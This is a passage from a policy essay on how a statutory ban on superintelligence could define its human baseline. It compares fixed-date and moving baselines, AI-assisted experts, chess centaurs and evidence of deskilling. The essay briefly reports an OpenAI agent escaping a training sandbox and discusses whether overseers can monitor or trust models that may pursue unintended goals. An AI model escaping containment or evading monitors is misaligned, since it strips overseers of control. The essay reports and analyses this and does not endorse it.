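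*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a November stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. The day before, in its safety report on the newly released Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the judgment uncertain. A comparison with the previous year would have been less likely to reveal a doubling, because AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research by then.

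Google's working policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, names no baseline year, although Google DeepMind's researchers put one in their theoretical report. A model reaches the first research threshold if its use has made AI progress accelerate substantially "from historical rates", and a reviewer in 2030 could count the 2029 rate as historical. For misuse, Google compares against "a baseline without generative AI". A model reaches the automation threshold if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost, and those teams will change as their tools do.

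| Company | Ability | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | help with known biological or chemical weapons | novices with the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI | AI research | its own researchers and rate of progress in 2024 |
| Anthropic | novel biological or chemical weapons | a well-resourced team with, for example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| Anthropic | AI research | progress without significant AI contributions |
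| Google | misuse | people without generative AI |
| Google | AI research | "historical rates", no period given |

A condition such as "without generative AI" excludes one kind of tool but lets people's skills and other tools change. Specifying a year fixes more, though drafters may not realize which tools that includes. The tools of 2021 included GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI sold to software developers, and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

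### The argument for a fixed date

The argument has four premises.

1. Legislators want to ban superintelligence because of what such a system could do.
2. Better tools in people's hands do not reduce what the system can do.
3. A baseline that follows people as they adopt AI hides gradual change.
4. Developers can know a dated line in advance.

OpenAI's leaders recently argued for something close to a moving baseline. *People must remain in control of the future*, which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Altman added that the limits can rise with confidence in safety measures and "as human capabilities grow" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Altman and Brockman want developers to show adequate safeguards before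 passing each threshold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common scale, but do not propose a first limit.

Altman and Brockman think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This suggests that the danger comes from the gap between a system's ability and that of its supervisors, not from the system's ability alone. Better tools for the supervisors could narrow that gap.

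But a baseline of "humans" or "experts" does not measure that gap. The supervisors are particular people with particular tools, and a law on supervision could test them directly. Good tools also don't guarantee control. OpenAI's engineers had some of the best AI tools available when one of the company's agents escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, and the company paused training of its strongest models in September. That escape is a reason not to write an assumption of control into a definition, though it does not show that control is impossible. Because the gap matters, legislators could add a rule on supervision to a fixed definition.

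Few people would dispute the second premise. A system that can design a pathogen can still do so after biologists buy better software. A developer might reply that the ability matters less once many people have it. Google reasons this way about releases, arguing that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing another probably adds little risk. By the same logic, if experts with the tools of 2029 can do what a new system does, banning the system would do little to protect anyone.

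This reasoning suits a company deciding about one model better than a legislature deciding about an industry. Ten companies can together raise the total risk even if each adds little to what the other nine already sell. Anthropic, which also weighs marginal risk, promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. An AI system can also score the same as a single expert with an excellent assistant but operate at a larger scale. Genewein and colleagues point out that an operator can copy an AI system along with everything it has learned and run as many copies as the hardware allows.

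The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the hidden change of the third premise in a 1995 essay, "Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries". He argued that each generation of scientists takes as normal the fish stocks that existed when its members began their careers, and measures later losses from there. By the time the next generation starts, the stocks have shrunk, and that smaller size becomes the new normal. Pauly wrote that a colleague's grandfather was annoyed in the 1920s by bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden. Pauly wanted fisheries scientists to treat such stories as data because their records began too late.

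Some invented numbers show how the same thing could happen under a superintelligence ban. Suppose the ban covers systems that score 50% above experts. Experts score 100 in 2026, and better AI tools raise their score by 30% a year. Each year's best system scores 25% above that year's experts. Under a moving baseline the ban never applies, although the best system scores 357 by 2030. With the baseline fixed at 100, the threshold stays at 150, and the best system passes it in 2027 with a score of 162.5. Each annual comparison under the moving baseline is correct, but none shows that the best system's score has nearly tripled since 2026.

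The comparison with fish is imperfect because shrinking stocks are a loss, while better tools leave people better off. Society may also adjust to a technology because it has learned that the technology is harmless. Pocket calculators beat everyone at arithmetic, and few people would want the law to measure computers against the clerks of 1960. Good experience is a reason to raise a limit, but a moving baseline would rise as people bought new software, even if that software had caused a string of accidents. With a fixed baseline, legislators can look at the record before raising it. Altman and Brockman's proposal is closer to this approach than to a purely moving baseline because it demands safeguards at each step.

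A developer who starts a system in 2027 and expects to finish in 2029 can look up a 2026 baseline in advance, but with a moving baseline would have to forecast how good people will be in 2029. Looking up the baseline works only if someone has measured it. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique on an online forum, argues that OpenAI's dated threshold for AI research can't be measured because the company never specified what counts as a generation of improvement or how many months "several" means. It also estimates that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the company had to act. DeepMind's group of experts is even harder to measure because it never existed.

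The fourth premise is therefore strong for a present date, when a regulator can test people and publish the scores, but weak for a past one. Testing unaided people years later also has its own difficulties. The other three premises support a fixed line without favouring any year.

### Comparing 2010, 2021 and the year of enactment

The choice of date matters mostly because experts' tools improve. An expert from 2010 and one from 2026, each working with books and a calculator, probably have similar mental ability and differ mainly in what their field has discovered. If each uses the best software of their year, the 2026 expert is far ahead.

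| Reference date | Tools on the human side | What the date leaves out | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | search engines, spreadsheets, algebra software | language models, AI agents, later science | few usable records of human scores |
| 2021 | the same, plus AlphaFold, GPT-3 and the first coding assistants | capable chatbots, AI agents | some AI remains on the human side |
| Enactment, all tools allowed | the best AI on sale that year | only later AI | the ban starts above existing products |

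The imagined 2030 system would be illegal under all three dates, since it outperformed even experts with 2026 tools. The choice of date changes the legal status of weaker systems, including many that companies already sell.

A 2010 date excludes AI assistance most thoroughly, but it also excludes knowledge gained since then. Biologists in 2010 did not have CRISPR, the gene-editing method developed from 2012, so a system could beat them at genetics by using a technique that students now learn. Giving the experts of 2010 ten years to invent new methods, as DeepMind's definition seems to do, reduces the problem, but their score would then have to be guessed.

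A 2021 date leaves a much smaller gap in knowledge. The baseline is also easier to reconstruct, because a tester can still find experts who trained before chatbots and give them 2021 software. Drafters would need to decide whether to allow GPT-3 and AlphaFold.

If the statute uses the year of enactment and allows all tools, the baseline is experts using the best AI on sale that year, and the ban covers only systems that clearly outperform them. That permits nearly everything then on the market. It might still outlaw a stronger model that a company keeps for internal use, since the experts would have no access to it. Companies would also have a reason to release powerful products before the law takes effect, because each release would raise the baseline. Tax changes can prompt similar rushes, so legislators sometimes make them effective from the day they are announced. A superintelligence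 law could likewise use the date its sponsors introduced the bill.

The most workable baseline probably combines people and tasks from the year of enactment with tools from 2021. A regulator could then test living experts on current problems, with current scientific knowledge but without the AI tools that would raise the baseline.

### Mathematics and the words "virtually all domains"

Existing AI systems have surpassed the mathematicians of 2010 and 2021 on some famous problems. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A month earlier, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic puzzles. A computer checked the proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Genewein and colleagues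 list other results from the same year. AI proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An OpenAI model proved that the equations for a fluid under an outside force can break down in finite time.

All four questions were open in 2010 and in 2021. Under a statute that compared systems with the best individual mathematicians of either year, these systems would count as ahead, at least on such problems. DeepMind's bar is much higher, and the evidence is less direct. Generations of mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but never with tens of thousands working together under one plan. The definition also requires a system to win "reliably", and published successes do not show how often the same system failed on other problems.

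DeepMind's definition of superintelligence requires superhuman ability across "virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity", so surpassing humans in mathematics alone would not be enough. Genewein and colleagues use this requirement to exclude AlphaFold and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. They also expect AI abilities to be "jagged" compared with human ones. Under such wording, a system's legal status would depend on its weakest fields. It could pass the 2010 baseline in mathematics, programming and biology and stay legal for years because it was mediocre at something else. If "activity" includes physical work, poor robotics could keep it legal.

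That is a serious defect in a ban meant to prevent disasters, because the last abilities to reach human level may not be the dangerous ones. OpenAI judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A test of "virtually all domains" gives no special weight to that skill.

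Sanders and Casar's "broad range of domains or tasks" has the opposite effect, since a system with enough strong fields qualifies despite its weak ones. The date then matters far more. Under a "match or exceed" rule, a court could well find that the leading models of 2026 qualify if the baseline is experts of 2010. It probably could not if the baseline is experts who use the AI of 2026, unless those experts added so little that the model alone matched them. Drafters therefore have to choose the date and the breadth together.

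### Products already in ordinary use

A fixed date could criminalize selling, and perhaps using, ordinary software. With an early date and a loose test of how broad a system's abilities must be, the ban might cover the AI assistant an office uses to write code and translate letters. Voters would not recognize that as superintelligence, and prosecutors would be unlikely to bring a case, so the statute would be unenforceable from the start.

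Drafters could exempt every system on sale when the law passes, but companies update these products constantly, so the exemption would have to specify how much improvement ends it. Requiring systems to beat the human baseline by a larger margin avoids that problem, since an early date is harsh only when the margin is small. DeepMind's definition uses the earliest date of the three but probably outlaws no product now on sale, because under it a system must outperform a whole research field, in a tenth of the time, in nearly every domain.

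A fixed baseline becomes harder to maintain as computing gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the cost of running a given AI workload falls fourfold each year. At that rate, work that needs a billion dollars of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A line that only the richest companies could cross in 2026 might be within a hobbyist's reach by 2036. Supporters of a ban can answer that a dangerous ability is still dangerous when it is cheap, and that a moving baseline would legalize it just when the most people could misuse it. But they would have to accept enforcement against far more people.

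Company policies give some idea of what happens when products reach a fixed line. OpenAI's policy is to halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. As Astra approached the cybersecurity threshold, OpenAI began to rewrite the policy, and it later announced stronger safeguards for the model's release. Anthropic revised its research threshold in April and July, then declared in November that it had reached the threshold. Both companies had reasons besides convenience, since Anthropic was correcting ambiguous wording and OpenAI's policy had always allowed work to resume once safeguards existed. Still, a company can change its own line within weeks. Changing a statute takes a vote, so a line set in law would withstand commercial pressure for longer, but any mistake in it would also take longer to correct.

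## Comparing AI with people who use AI

A fixed baseline does not account for improvements in the tools of people who would have to oversee an AI system or defend themselves against it. Supporters of a moving baseline think these improvements should affect which systems a law forbids.

### The argument for a moving baseline

The argument extends the point about the gap between a system and its supervisors to anyone the system might be used against. A program that finds security flaws in other software threatens a bank if the bank's engineers can't find the same flaws first. If the engineers have an equally good program, they can fix the flaws before a thief uses them. Genewein and colleagues mention a case in which AI found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, and drafted the fixes.

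Suppose the danger from a system depends on the difference between its ability and that of defenders using the tools they have. A system that scores 150 is then a serious threat to defenders who score 100 and a much smaller one to defenders who score 300. A line fixed at 150 gives the same legal result in both cases.

A fixed baseline can also hinder defenders. Criminals and hostile governments may ignore a ban that hospitals and power companies have to obey. Genewein and colleagues expect cheaper AI to make both attackers and defenders use far more of it, and they suggest that this work may need the strongest models available. A permanent ban on AI more capable than the experts of 2026 could eventually outlaw the software that keeps attackers out.

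Britain's superintelligence bill relies on the same idea, since a court would very likely judge the authorities as they are at the time of the case. ControlAI's draft covers systems that can subvert the authorities "in the exercise of their functions", and police officers carry out those functions with whatever AI software their force has bought. The draft's precautions can also change, since the minister must review the threat assessment behind them at least every six months.

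The argument gives less support to a baseline of "humans" or "experts", because that baseline does not measure particular defenders. Attackers choose weak targets, so a rise in the average expert's score does not protect a hospital that has bought no new software.

### Giving people the system under test

Suppose that a law compares an AI system with people who may use any AI tool. Unless the law says otherwise, they may use the very system they are competing with. They can give it the task and hand in its answer unchanged. Let S now be the score of the system working alone, and H the best score people can reach when they may use it. Then

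H ≥ S

People who use the system as well as they can never score lower than it does, because they can hand in its answers unchanged. H is higher than S if they can improve on those answers and equal to S otherwise.

A ban on systems that "exceed" human performance applies only if S > H, which is impossible because H is at least S. Adding a margin raises the threshold further. With a margin of 1.5, the ban applies only if S > 1.5 × H, so the system would have to score more than 1.5 times its own score. With or without a margin, the ban covers no system, however capable AI becomes. A ban on systems that "match or exceed" people could cover some systems, because it applies when S = H, the point at which people can add nothing to what the system does alone.

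The inequality assumes that people have access to the system, but before release only the developer does. If the statute's human baseline includes "publicly available" tools, a system could exceed that baseline the day before its release but not the day after. The developer might still be guilty of having built it, but could make its continued operation legal by releasing it to the public, even though a ban is meant to prevent such releases.

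Even if a definition excludes the tested system by name, people could still build and use a superintelligence of their own. DeepMind closed this loophole with its 2010 date. In any realistic exam, a time limit also prevents this, because people can't build a leading AI model in a few hours. But a baseline that gives people years to work on a problem also needs a rule on what they may build.

The inequality also applies only to exams, where people and the system work on the same problem. The British test is closer to a contest, in which the system tries to do something and the authorities try to stop it. The police could run a copy of the system and ask it to defend them, but they could not be sure that it would, because if the system pursues unintended goals, its copy may too. A moving baseline therefore makes a comparison of test scores empty, but not the British definition.

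### Experiments with human-AI teams

People don't always perform at their best, and many are reluctant to hand over a task completely. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, in which researchers measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

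The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 behind it. Both patterns appeared in one experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with AI 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and people with AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer.

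A superintelligence would be the stronger partner on nearly every task, so the hotel reviews are the closer parallel. However, most of the AI in these experiments was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the work for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 worse than the better of the two alone.

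Caution is warranted because the results varied widely between experiments, and the authors checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage and included only peer-reviewed work, which lags behind the newest models. But the two analyses found the same pattern even though they share almost no studies.

Two medical trials help explain why people get so much less from AI than it could give them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some could consult one of three language models, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, a lower rate than people without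 them.

Bean and colleagues traced the loss to two causes. Users often left out symptoms, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds to three quarters of the conversations. Many users also left the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking about symptoms, but they still can't take account of any that users don't report.

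Doctors did better but still left much of the benefit unused. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had 101 American physicians write treatment plans for difficult cases, with and without AI. Those with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, outscored those without AI but scored below the leading models working alone. They exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average and left out many of its good suggestions. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both their actual plans and GPT-5.4 as they used it. The doctors therefore knew things that the model had missed, and H was higher than S in that trial, although the doctors didn't reach H.

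Telling people to trust AI more isn't a remedy, because some of its advice is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician took the advice 64.3% of the time. Supporting citations raised the rate at which physicians accepted correct advice from 34% to 77%, but lowered the share who resisted incorrect advice from 92% to 35%.

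These results show a problem with either baseline drafters might choose. If the human baseline is what people could achieve with the system at their best, the ban never applies. If it is what ordinary people actually achieve with the system, the ban may apply because they use it badly. In Bean's trial, the models alone scored more than 2.7 times as high as the people using them, which would easily exceed a margin of 1.5, yet nobody would call those models superintelligent. A developer could also escape such a ban without changing the system's own ability, by redesigning the screen so that users typed in more of their symptoms.

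### Chess players and their engines

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that can beat them. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 and went on to promote "advanced chess", in which each player consults a chess program, or engine. People and engines playing together became known as centaurs. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024), centaurs outperformed both the best humans and the best engines in a series of "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Centaur players reported learning where they were stronger than their engine and where it was stronger, even though it was already superhuman overall. In a passage quoted in *Effective Generative AI* (2024), Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good working method could beat a strong computer alone.

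By 2006, chess engines on ordinary desktop computers were beating the world's best players. For some years afterward, a person using an engine could still do better than the engine alone, though no unaided person could match it. A law comparing engines with people free to use them would have left every engine of that period legal, even if it banned any engine that could "match or exceed" those people.

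Correspondence chess shows how far the human contribution has since declined. Players may use engines freely and have days or weeks for each move. In the 32nd world championship, which ended in 2022, one player forfeited nearly all his games and another lost through what was probably a clerical error. The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports one ordinary win in the other 120 games. The champion, Jon Edwards, spent thousands of hours trying unsuccessfully to win a single game.

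Edwards used to win by finding moves that engines had missed. In one game he played a rook move instead of the drawing line favoured by a published book and the engines of the time. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, writes that strong events now regularly end without a win, and attributes this to neural-network engines. He thinks the main hope left for human players may be slow manoeuvring over dozens of moves, where a small advantage lies too far ahead for the engine to detect.

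The draws don't prove that people add nothing. Many experts believe that a perfectly played game of chess is a draw, so two players who make almost no mistakes will nearly always draw, whether or not people contributed to the moves. Similarly, if the tasks in a legal test are so easy that the system and the assisted experts both get nearly full marks, they will appear equal even if one is far more able. The task basket has to contain problems that neither can finish.

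People's role may also change instead of disappearing. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, argues that as machines improve, people's contribution can shift, for example from choosing moves to managing several engines. Shoresh simulated a team of an engine and a program trained to play like a human, and found that it had a lot of potential. But a neural network trained to recognize which partner to trust did so better than a chess expert, so people may not keep the job of managing engines either.

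### DeepMind's "human obsolescence" definition

Genewein and colleagues considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually the same alone as when working with a large group of people. In the notation above, this is the case S = H. A "match or exceed" ban that lets people use the tested system in the comparison therefore applies the same definition, whether or not its drafters intended it.

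This comparison is attractive because both sides have the same AI. The definition measures only how much people add, so it doesn't matter that one side has people as well. It also needs no reference date or list of tools. Chess engines have moved towards the threshold as the human contribution has shrunk, which fits the intuition that a machine has surpassed people when they can no longer help it.

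Genewein and colleagues set the definition aside for two reasons. It sets a higher bar than their fixed-date definition, perhaps much higher, if people can use AI to extend their abilities far into the range of superintelligence. It may also lead people to think, mistakenly, that they would have no role left. Even if people could add no thinking to a powerful system, they would still have to direct it towards results they find useful.

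A high bar for superintelligence is a matter of terminology in a research report, but in a ban it makes the law apply too late. Suppose a system can do in a day what a research institute does in a year, but a group of biologists can still improve its answers by two percent because they know how a certain laboratory is run. The system is not superintelligent under this definition, although it would be as dangerous as one the biologists could not improve.

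In the experiments, people often make the result worse, which creates another problem. A team that scores well below the system alone is not performing "virtually identically" to it, so on a literal reading the system fails the definition because its human partners lowered the score. Drafters could fix this by asking whether people improve on the system instead of whether the two scores are equal. They would also have to prevent developers from deliberately leaving out an easily added feature, such as access to a search engine, so that human helpers could always improve on the system by supplying it. The rule in the Sanders-Casar summary about systems that "can easily be modified" would help with that.

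### Allowing only earlier tools

The obvious fix is to let people use only AI systems older than the one being tested. They can then no longer hand the task to that system, so the comparison is meaningful again. This also resembles oversight in practice, where a company often has to check a new model with tools it already trusts.

An example with invented numbers shows what the repair does. An unaided expert scores 100, and the law covers a system that scores more than 1.5 times the human baseline. People who use the previous system score 1.05 times as much as it does, because they correct some of its mistakes. A developer then builds Systems 1 to 4, which score 140, 200, 290 and 420. System 1 has no predecessor, so the people it is compared with work unaided.

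| System | Score | People with the previous system | Moving line (1.5 times the people) | System's score divided by the people's | Under a fixed line of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 100 | 150 | 1.40 | legal |
| 2 | 200 | 147 | 220.5 | 1.36 | illegal |
| 3 | 290 | 210 | 315 | 1.38 | illegal |
| 4 | 420 | 304.5 | 457 | 1.38 | illegal |

Under the moving baseline, every system is legal, including one that scores 4.2 times as high as an unaided expert. Under the fixed baseline, the ban applies from System 2 onwards. In the previous section's example, the moving baseline rose because experts were assumed to improve by 30% a year. Here it rises because of the developer's own products.

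In general, the human baseline is 1.05 times the previous system's score, and the law applies above 1.5 times the baseline. A system is therefore illegal only if it scores more than 1.5 × 1.05 = 1.575 times as much as the one before it. The unaided expert's score of 100 doesn't affect this limit, so the law only restricts how much higher one AI system can score than the previous one.

A developer can legally make a large jump by splitting it into smaller ones. Going straight from 140 to 290 would be illegal, since the line is at 220.5, but releasing the system that scores 200 in between makes both steps legal. Ten releases, each scoring 1.5 times the last, would legally take the developer from 140 to about 8,000. The rule would allow those releases to come a week apart.

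Drafters could slow this down by allowing only tools that have been on sale for at least a year. If the four systems came out a year apart, nothing in the table would change. If they came out six months apart, the people compared with System 2 could not use System 1, so the line would be 150 and System 2 would be illegal. This version of the law would limit how fast AI may improve, which some people want and which would give overseers time to learn their tools. But a ban on superintelligence is supposed to set a ceiling on ability, and this version sets none.

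A supporter of the moving baseline can reply that the table shows the law is working. The ratio between each system and the people facing it stays near 1.4, so the overseers of System 4 are in no worse a position than those of System 1 were, and the danger has not grown if it depends on that ratio.

I think this reply depends on whether the overseers can trust System 3. If System 3 does what they ask, their score against System 4 is about 305. If it doesn't, their score is 100, and System 4's is 4.2 times as high. The developer probably built System 4 from System 3 or with its help, so the two may share faults. When Wu and colleagues had language models check each other's medical advice, teams of models from different companies did better than models from one company reviewing their own work, which suggests that models from the same source make similar mistakes. A law that counts AI help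 on the human side could at least require that the help come from a different developer.

The result is also very sensitive to how well people use the earlier tool. The factor of 1.05 assumes that they do slightly better than the tool alone. If they merely hand in its answers, the factor is 1, the lines for Systems 2 to 4 become 210, 300 and 435, and all three systems are still legal. If they do slightly worse than the tool, with a factor of 0.95, the lines fall to 199.5, 285 and 413, and all three systems are illegal.

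People with AI sometimes score lower than the AI alone and sometimes higher. They scored about 0.95 times as much as the AI alone in the experiment on hotel reviews, and about 1.23 times as much in the one on birds. A court could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same system depending on which tasks the tester chose and how much practice the contestants had.

### Who counts as a typical AI-assisted person

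A law could compare AI with people using whatever tools they normally use. The baseline would then depend on how many people have adopted AI. As of August 2026, 16% of American employees used AI at work every day, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and between 8% and 17% in the other industries that Gallup lists.

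Even people who use AI do most of their work without it. The GenAI Adoption Tracker, a national survey, found that 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work in May 2026, but that it accounted for only 6.3% of all working hours (Nordqvist 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). An exam that matched ordinary working life would let contestants use AI for about one hour in sixteen.

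AI also affects its frequent users unevenly. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reported for Gallup in November that these users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most say their mental effort hasn't changed. These answers about time and effort don't measure the quality of their work, so a regulator couldn't turn them into a baseline.

The four-system example shows how a baseline of typical people would work. Suppose people who use System 2 every day score 210 and everyone else scores 100. If 16% of people use it daily, the average is about 118 and the line is about 176, so System 3, which scores 290, is illegal. It would become legal once about 85% of people used System 2 every day. If the law refers to the median person, the line moves suddenly. It stays at 150 while fewer than half of people use System 2 daily, because the median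 person scores 100, and jumps to 315 once more than half do, because the median person then scores 210.

The answer also depends on what counts as using AI. The median American employee already qualifies if a few times a year is enough, but only one in six employees does if the use must be daily. A superintelligence law most needs to describe the people who would oversee such a system, and they differ from both groups because they are specialists with unusual tools and a good deal of practice.

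The baseline also depends on whom the tester recruits. Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2026 analysis that crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay and are cheap to recruit, tended to gain less from AI than other participants. In Wu's trial, some physicians barely used the AI the researchers gave them. A tester who recruited such people would get a lower baseline, and therefore a stricter ban, than one who recruited keen users.

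Drafters can remove most of this uncertainty by describing the contestant in the statute, for example as a specialist in the field who has practiced with certain tools for forty hours and may submit a tool's answer unchanged. But they would then have to name the tools, which would fix the baseline until someone updates the list.

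## Loss of unaided skill

Drafters can forbid all AI tools instead of naming particular ones. The law would then compare a system with present-day people working without AI, who may still use books, calculators and ordinary software. This is a compromise between a fixed-date baseline and a baseline of AI-assisted people. It looks stable because new AI products can't raise the human score.

People keep a skill by practising it, and they practise less when AI does the work, so the scores of unaided people can fall as AI spreads. This is a form of baseline drift, a change in the human baseline caused by changes in people rather than in the AI system tested.

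### Three reasons for a low score

Deskilling means losing an unaided skill, or failing to acquire it, because a tool does the work. A radiologist who once read X-rays well may no longer be able to without AI, and a trainee who always had AI may never have learned how. Medical writers often use "deskilling" only for the radiologist's case and call the trainee's "never-skilling". *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* traces both terms to Berzin and Topol. People who are merely out of practice may do badly on their first day without AI but recover after a few weeks.

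A single test can't show whether someone who does poorly without AI is out of practice or never learned the skill. A tester would have to let people practise without AI and then test them again. A law could remove the effect of being out of practice by giving contestants a month to prepare, but a month would not replace years of training that someone never had.

Never-skilling lowers a baseline slowly, because new workers replace old ones a few at a time. Suppose one worker in forty retires each year, and the replacements score 20% lower without AI. The average then falls by half a percent a year, or 5% in ten years. If existing workers lose skill, the average can fall much faster.

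### Doctors who search for growths in the bowel

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of the doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI programs can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help detect adenomas in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after it. The 19 doctors had about 27 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their adenoma detection rate without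 AI fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

The study was observational, and the centres' workload grew at the same time. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that doctors may have had less time or been more tired. He also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, rather than change their habits. Budzyń and colleagues add that the largest falls came at the centres with the highest rates beforehand, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

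Another figure from the study supports the critics. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the earlier rate without AI. Trials usually find that AI raises detection, so something other than lost skill may have lowered the later rates both with and without AI. But the gap between the AI-assisted examinations and the earlier ones was not statistically significant after adjustment for differences between patients.

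A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The outcome was the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres, a less established measure than adenoma detection. The experienced doctors' rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The less experienced doctors' rate was 31.9%, then 39.5%, then 36.3%. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

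Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI, since the Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without it. On this view, the Polish doctors were out of practice or had got used to waiting for the marks on the screen. Low reliance on the AI may also explain the Norwegian result. The experienced doctors in that trial gained nothing from the AI, perhaps because they paid little attention to it, and people who don't rely on a tool have little reason to lose skill through it. The data are consistent with a modest fall in these doctors' skill, but a fall as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely.

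Sánchez's (2026) review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, relies on the Polish study alone for evidence that doctors had lost unaided skill. Sánchez concludes that such studies do not establish how large or lasting the harm is. The Norwegian trial, which he does not include, strengthens his case for caution.

### Students and programmers who learn with AI

The evidence on people who are still learning is stronger, because researchers could assign them to AI at random. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave some high-school students in Turkey OpenAI's GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. According to KQED, students with an ordinary chat version solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test taken without AI. Students with a version that gave hints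 instead of answers solved 127% more practice problems than students without AI, and the harm on the test largely disappeared.

The experiment covered one subject over four 90-minute sessions. Students with the chat version learned less of the new material, but this doesn't mean they lost anything they already knew. The result for the hint version also suggests that the harm comes from how people use AI, not from AI itself.

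*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, found a similar effect among working programmers. The researchers asked 52 developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them had used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. On a quiz taken afterward without AI, this group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, partly because some members spent a long time writing questions for the assistant.

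Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How the developer used AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| asked questions at first, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% |
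| had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% |

The groups are tiny and the developers chose their own approach, so the table can't show that the approach caused the score. The quiz came straight after the tasks, and the developers used the assistant through a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents, which need fewer questions from users.

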